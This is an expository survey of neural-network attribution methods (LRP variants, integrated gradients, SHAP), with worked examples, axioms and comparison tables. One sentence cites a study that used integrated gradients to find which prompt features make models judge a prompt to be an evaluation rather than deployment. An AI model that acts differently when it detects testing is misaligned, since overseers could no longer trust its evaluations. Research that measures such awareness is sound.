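No complete set of scores could match leave-one-out here. The fault is that x₁ and x₃ swap scores even though the function is the same, which violates implementation invariance.

Transformers with *linear attention* leave out the softmax, so they can multiply queries, keys and values in either order. The paper's experiment used two such one-layer networks, trained to recognise handwritten digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. The networks had the same weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, where identical scores would give 1. The correlation between AttnLRP's scores and leave-one-out scores was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other.

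Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, as it must, but the scores' correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so invariance didn't make them good predictors of the effect of removing a pixel. In standard attention, the softmax between the two multiplications prevents this particular regrouping, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the problem matters in ordinary language models.

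### Which version agrees with leave-one-out?

For ordinary attention, the same paper used BERT, a 12-layer language model from 2018, in versions trained to classify the sentiment of short film-review sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). The researchers hid one token at a time, recorded the change in the output, and correlated these changes with each method's scores. They also deleted tokens cumulatively, once starting with the most relevant and once starting with the least relevant. A good ranking should make the output fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, leaving a large gap between the two curves.

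| Method | SST, correlation | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| IG | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out on SST, but barely better on IMDB. The paper suggests that this is because longer texts contain more correlated features. When several words express the same opinion, each has a small leave-one-out score, as in the earlier case where either feature alone was enough.

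This also helps explain how AttnLRP can score worse on correlation and still do better on a deletion test. The deletion test removes more and more tokens, so it also rewards finding words that back each other up. Leave-one-out scores do worse than both LRP methods on deletion, by a wide margin on IMDB. AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP is limited, though. The paper's text describes CP-LRP as worse on these tests, but its figures show this only for SST. Even there, AttnLRP is better at finding the tokens whose removal hurts most, while CP-LRP is better at finding those that hardly matter.

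To locate the source of the difference, the researchers switched layers, individually and in groups, from AttnLRP's treatment to CP-LRP's. On SST, switching any one of the first five layers left the correlation between 0.22 and 0.24. Switching layer 10 alone raised it to 0.32, and switching layers 7 to 12 together raised it to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 for switching all twelve. On IMDB, by contrast, switching the first seven to nine layers gave the best correlation, 0.30, while switching only the last two lowered it to 0.20. The paper's conclusion that the later layers cause most of the error therefore rests mainly on SST.

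One proposed cause of attribution errors in transformers is the straight-line approximation of the softmax. Suppose two tokens each have a score of 10 and their values are 4 and 8, so the output is 6. Setting the first score to zero would move almost all the weight to the second token and raise the output to nearly 8, a change of about 2. Multiplying the score by its slope predicts a change of 10. CP-LRP avoids this error because it sends no relevance through the softmax.

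On SST, using AttnLRP's rule in the first two layers and CP-LRP's in the other ten gave a correlation of 0.53 and a deletion gap of 0.95, better than either method alone on both measures. This result comes from one model and one dataset, but it suggests that the best rule may depend on the layer.

### A test with known answers

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on subject-verb agreement. Their 29,000 examples come from real sentences in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They applied each method to the difference between the logits of the two verb forms and checked whether the verb's subject got high relevance. They counted only examples where the model chose correctly.

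The comparison included ALTI-Logit, which also holds the attention weights fixed. It gives a share of the credit to each *MLP block*, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, but doesn't trace that share back any further. The table gives the percentage of examples in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Gradient-times-input | Random |
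|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 69 | 78 | not tested | 29 | 8 |
| GPT-2 small | 74 | 71 | 87 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-2 XL | 82 | 78 | 89 | 32 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 69 | 88 | 69 | 37 | 24 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 75 | 89 | 61 | 38 | 24 |

All three decomposition methods easily beat gradient-times-input, but their ranking depends on the model. AttnLRP is clearly ahead on Llama, while CP-LRP beats it on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, since the models have mostly similar components. The test assumes that a model that picks the right verb form uses the subject to do so. This is plausible, but a model could sometimes succeed by relying on another noun with the same grammatical number.

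These results make it hard to recommend one variant for every transformer. A user with a new model would have to test both on examples where the relevant tokens are known.

### Credit for a token's position

Attention by itself doesn't depend on word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. Older models add a position vector to each token's vector at the input. Many newer ones use *rotary encoding*, which rotates every query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position.

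Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that CP-LRP, AttnLRP and similar methods assign no relevance to position. When the position vector is part of the input sum, leaving out its share breaks conservation. Their correction treats each input as a token-position pair. For example, if an entry of the combined vector is 4, with 3 from the token and 1 from its position, a relevance of 8 splits into 6 for the token and 2 for the position. In rotary encoding, the rotation is one factor in a product, so AttnLRP's product rule gives it a share. Their method collects this share separately in each layer and adds it to the token's score.

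On a LLaMA 2 model trained to classify IMDB reviews, the correction did better than AttnLRP on all four perturbation measures, and the largest gain cut one error measure from 7.63 to 6.52. Gains were smaller when Llama 3 predicted the next token in Wikipedia text. The relevance of positions alone did almost as well as AttnLRP on the reviews, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. In image models, where a position is a place in the picture, the relevance of positions alone produced maps that covered whole animals, while AttnLRP's maps highlighted scattered patches. The combined maps matched the outlines of objects better than AttnLRP's in all three model sizes. They also did better when the researchers masked the least relevant patches first. When the researchers masked the most relevant patches first, AttnLRP did better in three of the six comparisons.

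The method's success depends on how it combines relevance across layers as well as on including position. Bakish and colleagues add up only the positive parts of the relevance from all layers. The final scores therefore can't represent evidence against the output, and they no longer add up to it, although conservation was the original argument for the correction. When the researchers removed this way of combining layers, the method fell behind AttnLRP on three of the four measures for the reviews.

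### Rules for operations instead of layers

Each new kind of layer has so far needed its own LRP rule and often its own software. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead gives rules for 47 basic operations on arrays of numbers, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Deep learning software already records these operations in a graph to compute gradients. The paper's system, DynamicLRP, passes relevance backwards through the same graph.

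The graph doesn't store everything LRP needs. The slope of a + b is 1 for both terms, so the software doesn't need to keep a and b, but LRP needs their values to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, called a promise, and continues back through the graph until it reaches an operation whose result the software stored. It then recomputes the missing values from that result and completes the division.

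Lee and Millan Arias checked the graphs of 15 models, including image classifiers, language models, the speech recogniser Whisper, and Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention. DynamicLRP had rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in them (99.92%). The other 25 were of two types.

This coverage shows that the system can run on the models, but not that each rule divides relevance well. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest sharing relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each term, the rule that Bach and colleagues gave as a bad example. Working with single operations also does not solve the problem of x₁x₂x₃, since the graph records which multiplication came first.

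DynamicLRP's faithfulness results are good but narrower than its coverage. One measure compares how fast the output falls when the most relevant parts of an image are blurred first with how fast it falls when the least relevant parts are blurred first. On the image classifier VGG16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, against 1.69 for an existing LRP library. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, and IG scored 0.10. For the transformer test, Lee and Millan Arias set DynamicLRP to skip the softmax, as CP-LRP does, so the result doesn't test a general softmax rule.

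They also tested two language models that answer questions about a passage. The highest-scoring token lay inside the correct answer for 93.70% of examples with RoBERTa-large and 95.06% with Flan-T5-large. This shows that the scores can be used to locate the answer, but it is weaker evidence that they identify the surrounding words that led the model to choose it.

### Steering a model while it runs

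Most uses of LRP explain an output after the model has produced it. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) uses relevance to change the output while the model is generating it. The method, called LIME, is for models that take text together with images or sound and sometimes describe objects or sounds that aren't there. It is unrelated to the older explanation method of the same name.

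Before the model produces each token, AttnLRP computes how much relevance goes to the image or sound and how much to the text. LIME then makes small changes to the keys and values, usually in seven steps, to increase the share that goes to the image or sound. A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones. The changes last for only one token and leave the trained weights unchanged.

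With the image model LLaVA-1.5, accuracy on yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture rose from 79.83% to 87.89%. In a captioning test, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 52% to 42.7%. The captions also mentioned fewer of the objects that were there, with recall falling from 75.2% to 72%.

The image's share of the relevance rose from 0.10 to 0.17, and the fraction of that share inside the box around the object rose from 0.27 to 0.35, although the method had no information about where the object was. Deliberately changing the relevance changed the answers in the expected direction, which is evidence that relevance is connected to what the model does. It is less clear evidence that the original scores were accurate, since even a rough measure of reliance on the image could be enough to push the model towards using it.

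## Integrated gradients: adding up slopes between a baseline and the input

LRP explains a decision using the activations from one forward pass. Integrated gradients (IG) instead computes the network's slopes at many points between the baseline and the input. For each feature, it averages the slopes and multiplies the average by the feature's change from baseline to input.

The slope at the input alone can mislead because of *saturation*, where an output stops responding to a feature that has already had its full effect. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient-times-input gives x an attribution of zero, even though x is the only input. Probabilities saturate too, since they can't rise above 1. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) explains logits instead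 of probabilities for this reason.

The IG score of feature i is:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the input x, along a straight line. The integral is the feature's average slope on that line. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance from the baseline is 2, so the score is their product, 1.

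### Checking the sum

For most networks nobody can solve the integral exactly, so software adds up slopes at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into m equal steps and take the slope at the end of each. With three steps in the example, the points are 2/3, 4/3 and 2, and the slopes are 1, 0 and 0. The average slope is 1/3, so the score is 0.67.

By completeness the score should be f(2) − f(0) = 1, so 0.33 is missing. The user can detect this gap without knowing the true integral, because two forward passes give the outputs at the input and the baseline. Five steps give 0.8 and 101 steps give 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding steps until the sum roughly matches the difference between the two outputs. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought it within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, which was highly nonlinear.

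Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) be the network's output at a fraction α of the way along the line from the baseline x′ to the input x. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) times the slope of f with respect to xᵢ. Integrating the slope of g from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the sum term by term gives the IG scores, so the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

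The proof needs the slopes to exist almost everywhere on the line. This condition still holds if the line crosses a few ReLU kinks, but it fails if the line runs along one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), where the slopes exist nowhere on the line and IG is undefined. Close to this input, IG exists but is unstable: x₁ gets all the credit at (1, 0.99), and x₂ gets all of it at (0.99, 1). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, prove that such jumps can occur in networks with ReLUs or maximums, but not in networks whose gradient changes smoothly.

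The check on the sum can also miss errors that cancel. For x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the correct scores are 1 and −1. A single step gives 2 and −2. Both pairs add up to zero, as they should, so the check shows no error even though the single-step scores are double the correct ones.

The error usually shrinks steadily as steps are added. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) found that the error in a variant of IG roughly halved each time the number of steps doubled. Some networks need few steps. For a classifier of handwritten digits, *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) measured a gap below 1% of the output change with as few as eight steps.

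The accuracy of the sum depends on where the points are placed as well as how many there are. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) shows that the error from each step is at most about half the square of the step's length times the rate at which the slope changes there. Its method therefore places the points to minimize the sum of these bounds.

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes the error by changing the network. It replaces ReLUs with a function that adds to each number a multiple of its square, so the output is a polynomial in the features. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, an old integration method, is exact for polynomials if it uses enough well-chosen points. For x⁴ between 0 and 1, for example, two points at about 0.21 and 0.79 give the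 exact score of 1, while two ordinary steps give 2.25. A network with L blocks that use this function needs 2^(L−1) points, so three blocks need four points. The guarantee doesn't extend to existing ReLU networks or to probabilities.

### From axioms to paths

Sundararajan and colleagues derived IG from requirements, or axioms, because they distrusted experiments. If the output falls when someone removes the highest-scoring pixels, the scores may be good, or the network may simply never have seen such a damaged picture. Besides completeness and implementation invariance, they require:

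- *Sensitivity*: if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a score other than zero.
- *Dummy*: a feature that the function doesn't depend on gets zero.
- *Linearity*: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

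The plain gradient fails the first of these, as saturation shows. IG meets them all, but the argument so far does not require a straight line. A *path method* can follow any route from the baseline to the input. At each small step along the route, it multiplies each feature's current slope by the change in that feature, then adds up these products to get the feature's score. The scores are complete for every route, by the same proof as before. The table shows four routes for the product x₁x₂.

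| Route from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ moves first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Along the curve x₂ = x₁² | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Once anticlockwise around the square, then x₁, then x₂ | −1 | 2 |

Economists had studied the same problem when dividing a project's cost among participants with different demands. IG corresponds to a method that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974. Suppose the cost is the square of total demand, and two departments demand 1 and 2 units, for a total cost of 9. Along the straight line from zero demand to these amounts, both departments face the same marginal cost, which averages 3 per unit, so they pay 3 and 6.

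Sundararajan and colleagues interpreted a theorem from this literature as showing that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They also proved that IG is the only path method that satisfies symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths can also satisfy the axioms. The Shapley value is one such average. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), it attributes ½ to each feature, while IG attributes everything to x₁.

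### What the uniqueness proof missed

Both parts of the argument have gaps. The cost-sharing theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so scores must be allowed to be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues show that this admits routes on which a feature reverses direction. The last route in the table is one of them. It meets all four axioms but gives x₁ a score of −1, even though raising x₁ never lowers the product. The theorem covers only routes on which no feature reverses direction, and averages of such routes, none of which can give a negative score here.

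They repair the claim by adding another axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values to their input values. For smooth networks, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly those that average scores over routes on which no feature reverses direction. These methods include IG and the Shapley value.

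The second gap is in the symmetry axiom. Lundstrom and colleagues credit Lerma and Lucas with pointing out that the axiom applies only when two features start at the same value and end at the same value. It therefore doesn't restrict the route for the input (1, 3). A method could take the straight line where the axiom applies and a different route everywhere else.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then proved that several other sets of axioms do lead to IG alone.

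| General conditions | Conditions that single out IG |
|---|---|
| One route without reversals | Symmetry, and scores that don't change when a feature changes units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius |
| Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity | The same condition on units, and *proportionality*: if the output depends only on the features' total, credit is proportional to their values |
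| Linearity, completeness, dummy | A feature whose slope is at least as steep everywhere gets at least as much credit per unit of change |
| The scores of ever closer polynomial approximations approach the scores of the function | Credit within a product is proportional to each feature's power |

In the last row, for example, x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) gives x₁ a score of 2/3 and x₂ a score of 1/3. This result applies only to smooth functions, and the third needs a small addition for ReLU networks.

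These theorems are sound, but they justify IG only to someone who accepts the extra conditions. Proportionality makes sense for dollars invested in a common fund, because the dollars are interchangeable, but it is harder to defend for neighbouring pixels or for an applicant's age and income. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely, and treat the extra axioms as a guide to where IG is suitable.

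### Choosing a baseline

The axioms assume that a baseline has already been chosen. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing one with an output near zero, so that the scores add up to approximately the network's output for the input. They also advise that the baseline have no content, because someone could slightly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. With that picture as the baseline, the attributions could contain traces of the alteration.

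A black image meets both conditions, but it gives black pixels no credit, as in the earlier example of the black cat. One remedy is to average the scores over several baselines. Suppose an image has a single pixel with a value x between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the model's score for "blackbird" is 1 − x. If the pixel is black, the output is 1. The pixel's IG score is 0 against a black baseline and 1 against a white one, so the average is ½. Averaged IG scores add up to the output minus the average output of the baselines, which is 1 − ½ = ½ in this example.

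*Expected gradients* extends this by using a sample of training images as baselines. Lundstrom and colleagues report that its inventors objected to all-black and all-white baselines because such images are unlike anything in the training data. The meaning of a score depends on the kind of baseline. It measures the effect of fine detail when the baseline is a blurred copy of the input, and how the picture differs from typical ones when the baselines are training images.

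More specifically, Morasso and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline on the *decision boundary*, where the network favours neither class. Suppose a model computes x − 100 and assigns positive outputs to one class and negative outputs to the other. The inputs 99 and 101 fall into different classes, but with a baseline of 0 they get nearly the same scores, 99 and 101. With a baseline of 100, which is on the boundary, the scores are −1 and 1, so the sign indicates the class. They want to use the sign this way in medicine, where it could show whether a larger brain region counts towards "healthy" or towards "Alzheimer's disease".

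Their algorithm, Informed Baseline Search, collects points on the boundary and then picks the best one for each input by a fixed criterion. They tested it only on synthetic data with few features. For now, the advice is easier to follow for tabular data than for images, where the boundary contains a vast number of points and the nearest may look identical to the input. Bach and colleagues had the same difficulty with root points.

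### Slopes collected far from real data

IG maps of photographs often look grainy, partly because a deep network's gradient can change sharply between neighbouring points. The straight line from a black image also passes through dim versions of the photograph, which may be unlike the training data, and IG counts slopes there as much as slopes near the real picture.

*FRInGe* (2026) reviews methods that change the route:

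- Guided IG moves first along the features with the smallest slopes, to avoid stretches where the gradient is unstable.
- Blur IG starts from a blurred copy of the picture and gradually sharpens it.
- Manifold IG uses a generative model to keep the route close to realistic images.
- Geodesic IG measures distance by how strongly the network responds, and looks for the shortest route under that measure.

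All these routes keep the scores complete, but some of the argument for IG no longer applies. If the route depends on the model, as in Guided IG and Geodesic IG, two models and their sum can each have a different route, so linearity is not guaranteed. The product example also shows how much the route alone can change the scores, even when they remain complete. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), which introduced Geodesic IG, names noise in its approximate routes as a limitation and suggests training a network to predict routes, which would avoid a new search for each image.

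*IDGI* (2023) keeps the same route but changes how each step counts. It divides a step into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part doesn't change the output, so *IDGI* treats the scores it produces as noise. This definition of noise is too strict. For x₁ − x₂, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is perpendicular to the gradient everywhere, so the whole attribution would count as noise, even though x₁ raises the output by 1 and x₂ lowers it by 1. Both numbers are unambiguous because the model is linear.

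### Words have nothing in between

Because words, unlike images, have no halfway points between them, IG draws its line for text between *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at the model's input. It computes a score for every number in a token's list and adds these to get the token's score.

Researchers have used several baselines for text. Sundararajan and colleagues used all-zero embeddings. They admitted that these are not a valid input, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural way to represent a word with no importance. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compares zeros with the padding token's embedding, the mask token's embedding and the average embedding. It keeps the markers at the start and end of the text the same in the baseline as in the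 input, so they get no credit.

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) argues that a model trained on embeddings of real words may have misleading slopes at the points between the baseline and the text. Its method bends the path so that these points lie close to actual words, and it did better than IG and other gradient methods in eight of nine settings.

Enguehard (2023) also objects, in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, that moving all the words at once can change the meaning of the whole sentence. Enguehard's method moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding and keeps the rest of the sentence fixed. Completeness then applies to each word separately, so a word's scores sum to the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word masked. This is exactly the word's leave-one-out score, which two forward passes would also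 give. The method therefore has the same weaknesses as leave-one-out scores, including giving zero credit to both of two words when either would be enough on its own.

A model can also learn to represent a missing word during training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B to fill in masked tokens, so its mask embedding represents "no information at this position". They use this embedding as the baseline for attributing outputs to input tokens. The baseline is therefore an input the model was trained on, though a point halfway between the mask embedding and a word's embedding still represents neither the mask nor a word.

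#### How many steps for a language model?

Recent studies divide the line into very different numbers of steps. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) used 50 steps and a baseline of zeros to find which parts of a prompt lead a model to treat it as a test. It had Phi-3 models answer either "Evaluation" or "Deployment" and used IG to explain the difference between the two logits. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) used only eight steps for models that take both text and images.

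Measurements suggest such step counts can be too low. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine step counts between 100 and 1,500. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, the completeness gap changed little beyond about 500 steps. The Qwen model needed more, and the researchers used 1,000. *XU-RS* (2026) compared prompts with 128 reference inputs, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. A study that uses far fewer steps should at least report its completeness gap.

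#### Does averaging the slopes help?

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, argue that adding up slopes along the line mostly makes attributions worse for language models. In one of their examples, Llama 3.2 predicts that a person is "liberal", and the slope at the real input points to the word "Columbia". IG instead gives large scores to the first tokens of the text. To find out why, they plotted the slopes at different points on the line. Where the embeddings were close to zero, the slopes were very large and concentrated on the earliest tokens. They trace this to *attention sinks*, the tendency of transformers to direct much of their attention to the first tokens regardless of what those tokens contain. Further along the line, words such as "and" often had the highest slopes.

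They also tested the scores on six models and two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating from German. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. Gradient-times-input found tokens with more influence than IG did in six of the twelve combinations. IG was clearly better in one, and in the other five the two were within 0.01 of each other.

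Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, got the opposite result with Llama 3.1 8B. They also replaced tokens with zeros, but measured how much higher the probability of the correct token was when they kept only the highest-scoring tokens than when they removed them. A larger difference is better.

| Method | Completing facts | Answering from a passage | Film reviews |
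|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient-times-input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| IG | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention weights | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

IG does much better than gradient-times-input on all three tasks. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer models, likewise found IG the most reliable of the gradient methods it tested. However, simply averaging the model's attention weights did better than IG in all three columns of the table, as did Jantsch and colleagues' new method.

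The studies used different models and tasks, which may explain much of the disagreement, but the number of steps may also matter. Liu and colleagues used 20 evenly spaced points, so a single point near zero, where the slopes are unusually large, represents a twentieth of the line. If the slopes fall quickly after that point, the sum overstates their effect, and some of the distortion is numerical error that more steps would remove. If the slopes stay large over a longer stretch, they would distort even the exact integral, and only a different baseline or route could help.

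## SHAP: averaging over the order in which features are added

IG moves every feature from the baseline to the input at the same time. The *Shapley value* instead adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the output. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to divide the winnings of players who cooperate in a game. In SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the features are the players and the network's output is the winnings.

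The calculation depends on the model's output for each *coalition*, a subset of features that count as present while all others count as absent. The *value function*, v, gives this output. In its simplest form, v sets absent features to their baseline values.

The function f = 2x₁ + x₂x₃ rises from 0 at a baseline of zeros to 3 at (1, 1, 1). Adding x₁ raises the output by 2 regardless of the order. Adding x₂ or x₃ raises it by 1 if the other has already been added, and by nothing otherwise.

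| Order of arrival | x₁ adds | x₂ adds | x₃ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | ½ | ½ |

The usual formula gives the same averages without listing the orders. For n features, the score of feature i is a sum over all coalitions S that don't contain i:

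φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The last bracket is the feature's *marginal contribution*, the amount it adds to S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. The marginal contribution of x₂ is 1 for the coalitions {x₃} and {x₁, x₃}, which have weights of 1/6 and 1/3, and 0 for the other two, so its score is 1/6 + 1/3 = ½.

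The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the value of all the features together minus the value of none. This is completeness.
- *Symmetry*: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get equal scores.
- *Dummy*: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- *Additivity*: the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of their scores.

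This is because the game is a sum of simple games, each of which pays a fixed amount only if every member of a particular group is present. In a simple game, players outside the group get nothing, by the dummy axiom, and players in the group split the amount equally, by symmetry and efficiency. By additivity, each player's share of the full game is the sum of its shares of the simple games. In the example, the group {x₁} is worth 2 and the group {x₂, x₃} is worth 1, which gives (2, ½, ½) again.

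IG meets versions of the same axioms but can give different scores, because it allows features to be partly present. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* describes how the Shapley value of a smooth function approaches IG if we split each feature's change into small steps, treat each step as a separate player, and make the steps ever smaller.

### What Lundberg and Lee added

Štrumbelj and Kononenko had proposed Shapley values for explaining predictions in 2010, as *shapr* (2025) recounts. Lundberg and Lee connected them with other attribution methods. They defined an additive explanation as a simple model of the form

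g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Six existing methods fit this form, including LRP, DeepLIFT and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the input.

"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" states a theorem that Shapley values are the only additive explanation with three properties, so the other methods must lack at least one of them. *Local accuracy* is the same as completeness. *Missingness* means that a feature already absent from the input gets a score of zero. *Consistency* means that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, the feature's score must not fall.

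The theorem is wrong as stated because Lundberg and Lee dropped the symmetry condition from an older proof, thinking the other conditions implied it. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* gives the counterexample of a method that always adds the features in one fixed order. This method has all three properties, but for f = 2x₁ + x₂x₃ the order x₁, x₂, x₃ gives (2, 0, 1), while the Shapley values are (2, ½, ½). Restoring symmetry, which few people would object to, repairs the theorem.

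Lundberg and Lee also compared the scores with people's intuitions. In one story, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and together they won $1 for each correct answer by the best of them, or $5. The Shapley value gives them $3, $2 and $0, because the men with 5 and 4 share the first $4 equally and the best one gets the last dollar. When online participants divided the money, their answers were much closer to SHAP's than to LIME's or DeepLIFT's. This is good evidence that people find the rule fair, but the comparison didn't test whether the scores help anyone predict what a network will do.

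The theorem also takes the value function v as given. It determines how to divide v among the features, but v depends on what it means for a feature to be "absent".

### Three meanings of "absent"

Most networks can't run with some of their inputs missing, so something has to fill the gaps. Sarpong and Commey call the value function often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, distinguish three main versions:

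- *Baseline*: absent features take their values from one fixed baseline input.
- *Interventional*, also called marginal: absent features take their values from a reference input drawn at random, such as a training example, and v is the average output over many draws. The features in the coalition keep their real values, whether or not the combination makes sense.
- *Conditional*, also called observational: v is the average output over only those inputs that share the coalition's values.

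If x_S denotes the coalition's features and X a random input, the interventional version is E[f(x_S, X_rest)] and the conditional version is E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. They are equal if the features are independent.

When features depend on each other, the difference can be large. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the model f = x₁, where x₂ is a copy of x₁ that the model ignores. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability. At (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so SHAP divides the remaining ½ between the two features.

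| Coalition | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Scores | (½, 0) | (¼, ¼) |

The versions differ only in the row for x₂ alone. The interventional version sets x₂ to 1 and still draws x₁ at random. The conditional version uses only inputs where x₂ is 1, and in all of these x₁ is also 1. It therefore gives each feature half the credit.

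A score of ¼ for a feature the model doesn't use is consistent with the dummy axiom. As Janzing and colleagues point out, the axiom applies to the game v, and x₂ does add something in the conditional game. The axioms that make the Shapley value attractive hold for v, and they carry over to the model only if the value function preserves them.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version on causal grounds. They distinguish a property of a person, such as income, from the number entered for it into the program. The numbers entered cause the output, however the properties themselves affect one another. To find the effect of one number, we should therefore set it and leave the others alone. In the example, observing that x₂ is 1 tells us that x₁ is 1 as well, but entering a 1 for x₂ has no effect on the output. The interventional value is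 the average output after such an intervention.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but, because it is hard to compute, approximated it by treating the features as independent, which gives the interventional version. By Janzing and colleagues' argument, the interventional version is the correct one, so researchers who tried to bring the software closer to the original definition were making it worse.

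Their experiments add little to the argument because the test is circular. They compared both versions on linear models and took each feature's weight times its difference from the average as the correct answer, which is the same as the interventional score for a linear model.

The main objection to the interventional version is that it runs the model on impossible inputs, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the copy example. *shapr* argues that a model's output has little practical meaning for combinations absent from its training data. These inputs can change the scores greatly. If the model is changed to f = x₁ + 10x₁(1 − x₂), the second term is zero on every input that occurs, so the output there is still x₁. The interventional scores at (1, 1) nevertheless change from (½, 0) to (3, −2.5), while the conditional scores stay at (¼, ¼). The large scores describe the model correctly and would matter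 to someone who expects damaged or manipulated inputs, but they are misleading for someone who wants to understand decisions about ordinary cases.

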